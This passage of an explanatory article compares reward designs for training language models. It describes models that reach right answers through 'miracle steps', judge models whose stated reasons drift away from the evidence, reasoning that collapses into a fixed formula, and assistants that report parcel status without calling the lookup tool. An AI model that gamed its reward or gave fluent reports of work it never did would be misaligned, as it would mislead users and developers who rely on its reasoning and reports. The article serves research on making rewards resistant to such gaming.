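| Miracle step | Writing the right value after steps that do not produce it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
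| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Many teachers would forgive a missing check that x is not zero, but few would accept a miracle step.

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini to check further solutions and compared its decisions with people's on 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 that people had found flawed, but it flagged 93 of the 555 that they had accepted. Yuan and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, yet people had accepted about a quarter of the solutions it flagged.

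Two larger models from 2025, GPT-5 and o4-mini, made similar mistakes. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. People found faults in the solutions behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, though o4-mini's solutions were terse and may have omitted steps it had worked out correctly.

### Scoring the derivation

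To fix this, Yuan and colleagues had Gemini write a 10-point rubric for each training problem. In the example they gave it, a proof that four points form a square earns 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion without gaps. They also instructed Gemini to make each rubric accept any valid method.

Gemini scored a large set of solutions against these rubrics, and a second 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict the scores. During training, this model's score, divided by 10, replaced the answer reward. A program no longer compared the final answer with the known one, so a solution with a wrong final answer lost only the points the rubric assigned to that answer.

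The score was informative but far from perfect. Of the right answers that scored 0 points, 98.2 per cent had flawed solutions, as did 17.6 per cent of those that scored all 10. Human checkers found only 19 errors in 1,320 of Gemini's own scores, so gaps in the rubrics may explain why some flawed solutions got full marks. The smaller model's errors in applying the rubrics could explain the rest.

Yuan and colleagues measured Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N solutions has the right answer, and a verified version in which that solution must also pass a check by Gemini. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7 per cent with the answer reward (about 8 problems) and 62.6 per cent with the rubric reward (about 19). Ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from 57.9 to 83.9 per cent, as calculated from the gaps of 31.2 and 21.3 points that the paper reports between the two measures.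 The policy trained with the rubric reward therefore found more right answers, even though that reward did not check them directly. The rubric reward also did better on the other three benchmarks.

A user normally sees one solution, not 1,024. Sampling so many also gives Gemini more chances to accept a flawed one. It wrongly accepts about 3 per cent of flawed solutions, so if its errors are independent, it would accept at least one out of 100 flawed solutions about 95 per cent of the time. These errors affect both models' scores, so the exact scores are more doubtful than the direction of the difference between them.

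### Fewer jumps and more small errors

Gemini also sorted the flawed solutions of the two trained models by type.

| Fault | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, while irrelevant errors rose by about three quarters. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to fuller working, which leaves more room for mistakes. In one of their examples, the rubric-trained model reaches the right answer by proving that applying a transformation twice returns a point to its starting position. It then miscalculates a coordinate in an unnecessary check. The answer-trained model had reached the same answer by confusing parts of the transformation with the whole.

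They argue that the policy did not simply learn to write more, because longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more errors, so this correlation cannot show whether the reward model favours length. Padding a solution and scoring it again would be a better test.

The table also leaves out every flawed solution to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Yuan and colleagues excluded these because a rubric reward cannot correct a fault that the rubric does not penalize. But a policy trained on rubric scores would likely produce more such solutions, so the exclusion probably makes the improvement look larger.

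Human annotators accepted the reasoning in 251 of 403 right answers from the answer-trained model and 304 of 457 from the rubric-trained one, leaving 152 and 153 flawed solutions respectively. On this sample, the rubric reward added sound solutions without reducing the number of flawed ones, whose share fell only from 38 to 33 per cent. The paper does not divide these labels by type of flaw, so miracle steps may still have become much rarer, but the overall improvement in reasoning was modest.

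In another run, the reward was three quarters rubric reward and one quarter answer reward. Yuan and colleagues report only how the length of its solutions changed, so its accuracy is unknown.

### Judges with the right verdict and the wrong reasons

Training a model to grade raises the same difficulty. The model writes its reasons and then a verdict, and developers can compare the verdict with a human label far more easily than they can check the reasons.

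In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judge models to choose the better of two answers. A judge lists the differences between the answers, separates those that matter from differences of style, turns the ones that matter into a short rubric, and applies it to pick a winner. The researchers taught the judges this procedure by fine-tuning them on examples from a larger model, then trained them further with GRPO.

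When the reward covered only the verdict, it rose about as high as under the full method, but the stated differences moved steadily away from the reference evidence. Chen and colleagues call this rationale drift. Their reference evidence was a list of important differences and criteria that the larger model had written for each pair. They kept a list only if it led to the verdict in the human label and its quotations appeared in the answers.

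Their reward therefore has a second part. Another model, the MetaJudge, rates from 0 to 1 how well each of the judge's claims matches an item on the reference list. One-to-one matching lets a claim count towards only one item, so a vague remark such as "the first answer is more accurate" cannot match several. A budget limits the number of claims that count to the number of items on the list, starting from the first claim, so adding more gives no extra chances. The reward is

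reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of the match scores ÷ number of reference items)

Suppose the list has four items and the judge makes ten claims. Only the first four claims count. If three of them match with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth matches nothing, the second factor is 2.4 ÷ 4, or 0.6. The judge earns 0.6 if its verdict is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the two parts were added with equal weight instead, a wrong verdict would still earn 0.6 for the matching claims, and a right verdict with no matching claims would earn 1.

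The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the two preference tests used earlier for reward models. The third column gives the rate of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, unmatched reasons | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict reward only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
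| Two rewards added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Multiplied, no budget | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Multiplied, no one-to-one rule | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Without the budget, the judge listed more than twice as many differences, which is the padding the rule was meant to prevent. Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled the rate of unmatched reasons. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has a polished style, but slightly raised it on RewardBench.

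A separate test used pairs on which human annotators had agreed. The verdict reward raised accuracy from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent, but the share of the reference evidence that the judge recovered fell from 68.3 to 54.1 per cent. With the full method, the judge reached 77.7 per cent accuracy and recovered 79.6 per cent of the reference evidence.

The measures of evidence give the full method an advantage, because it trained the judge to match reference lists like those used in testing, and language models wrote both sets. RM-Bench is a more independent check. The full method's lead of 2.1 points over simple addition suggests that multiplying helps, though the paper gives no margin of error. A good match with the reference lists also does not prove that the judge based its verdict on the reasons it wrote. Testing that would require changing the answers so that a stated reason no longer held, and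 checking whether the verdict changed.

### Reasoning that became a formula

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *IE-Critic-R1*, saw a more extreme version of this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge edited images. The model compares the pictures, writes its reasoning and gives a mark from 1 to 5. One part of the reward depends on how far this mark is from the average human mark. In the form of this reward they preferred, an error of half a mark gives 0.525 and an error of a whole mark or more gives 0.05. The other part is 1 if the output has the required format.

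When GRPO started directly from the general model, the judge began to write short, fixed and useless reasoning before its mark. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so the judge could use the same few words for every picture. The marks still correlated fairly well with human opinion (0.794 on average), so a developer who looked only at the marks would have missed the collapse in reasoning.

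Qu and colleagues kept the same reward but changed how the model was trained before GRPO. GPT-4o wrote explanations of the human marks, and the model learned from a mixture of these explanations and examples containing only a mark. GRPO then raised the correlation to 0.866, compared with 0.845 when the model had first learned from explanations alone.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Correlation before GRPO | Correlation after GRPO |
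|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.794 |
| Explanations only | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| Explanations and marks | 0.830 | 0.866 |

With the mixture, the reasoning grew to about 400 tokens during GRPO, whereas with explanations alone it shrank from 374 to 337. Qu and colleagues treat this growth as a sign of better reasoning, but they did not measure whether the longer explanations described the pictures correctly, and the reward still gave no credit for that. In the RightDiff experiment, the reasons drifted once only the verdict was rewarded, even after fine-tuning on well-supported reasons. A good starting point may therefore prevent an immediate collapse without keeping the reasons accurate over a longer run.

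### A good summary without the required tool call

Assistants that use tools can skip the work in another way. When a user asks where a parcel is, the assistant should look up the order and then report what it found. A judge that grades only the report may give credit to a fluent reply from an assistant that never looked up the order.

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to rate the final summary from 0 to 1. If the task requires a tool and the rollout contains no tool call, the summary's reward is set to −0.5, whatever the judge's rating. Even a bad summary receives at least 0 if it follows a tool call, so omitting a required call always results in a lower summary reward.

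In one training run, the share of rollouts without a tool call fell from 10–15 per cent to almost zero by the 50th update. Zhan and colleagues did not repeat the run without the rule, so other parts of the reward may have contributed. The rule also has no effect on a group where every rollout omits the call, because all the summary rewards are equal. Any tool call satisfies the rule, so a separate score has to check that the assistant chose the right tool and supplied the right details.

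Ordinary GRPO would add this tool score to the summary score and apply one advantage to the whole rollout, so a good summary could reinforce a poor tool call. Zhan and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each part of the output and apply it only to that part. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised success on their own test from 76.6 to 79.1 per cent and on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 31.9 to 41.0 per cent. The method needs a clear boundary between the two parts. A mathematical derivation and its answer lack one, because a reader judges the answer by the steps before it.

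### Condition, added term or one criterion

When each output receives a single reward, the reward formula determines which imperfect outputs training favours. For example, using invented scores, a sound derivation that ends in a slip might have a rubric score of 0.8 and a wrong answer, while a solution with a miracle step might have a rubric score of 0.2 and the right answer.

| Reward | Slip at the end | Miracle step |
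|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0 | 1 |
| Half answer, half rubric | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One quarter answer, three quarters rubric | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rubric only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Answer × rubric | 0 | 0.20 |

Making the right answer a condition for any reward favours miracle steps here. On a hard problem, GRPO can make this much worse. If seven of eight rollouts get the wrong answer and the eighth reaches the right one through a miracle step, the rewards are seven zeros and 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as if its reward were 1. Preventing this would require a separate condition on the derivation, such as a minimum rubric score below which the reward is zero.

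Correctness works best as a condition when an output that fails it has no value to the user and the check is reliable. Outputs with no value include a judge's wrong verdict, a report on a parcel that nobody looked up, and an image edit that doesn't make the requested change. The policy must also pass the check often enough to learn from its successes. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues selected pairs on which the fine-tuned judge was right in two to six of eight attempts.

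An added term suits cases where partial success is useful but other qualities still need protection. For instance, rewarding only legible text made generated pictures worse, but a picture with one misspelt word may still be useful. In mathematics, the answer's weight has to be low enough that a right answer cannot make up for a bad method. In the example above, the solution with the slip scores higher than the one with the miracle step only if that weight is below 0.375.

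When the method matters more than the answer, or the policy may have memorised the answers, correctness can be one criterion among several. Yuan and colleagues' results support this for competition mathematics, where the steps of a good solution are fairly definite and a rubric can cover most of them. In medical answers, scoring correctness this way let points from easy criteria offset a wrong decision. A mathematics rubric has the same weakness if it gives many points for stating a strategy and setting out the work, but few for the step that makes the problem hard.
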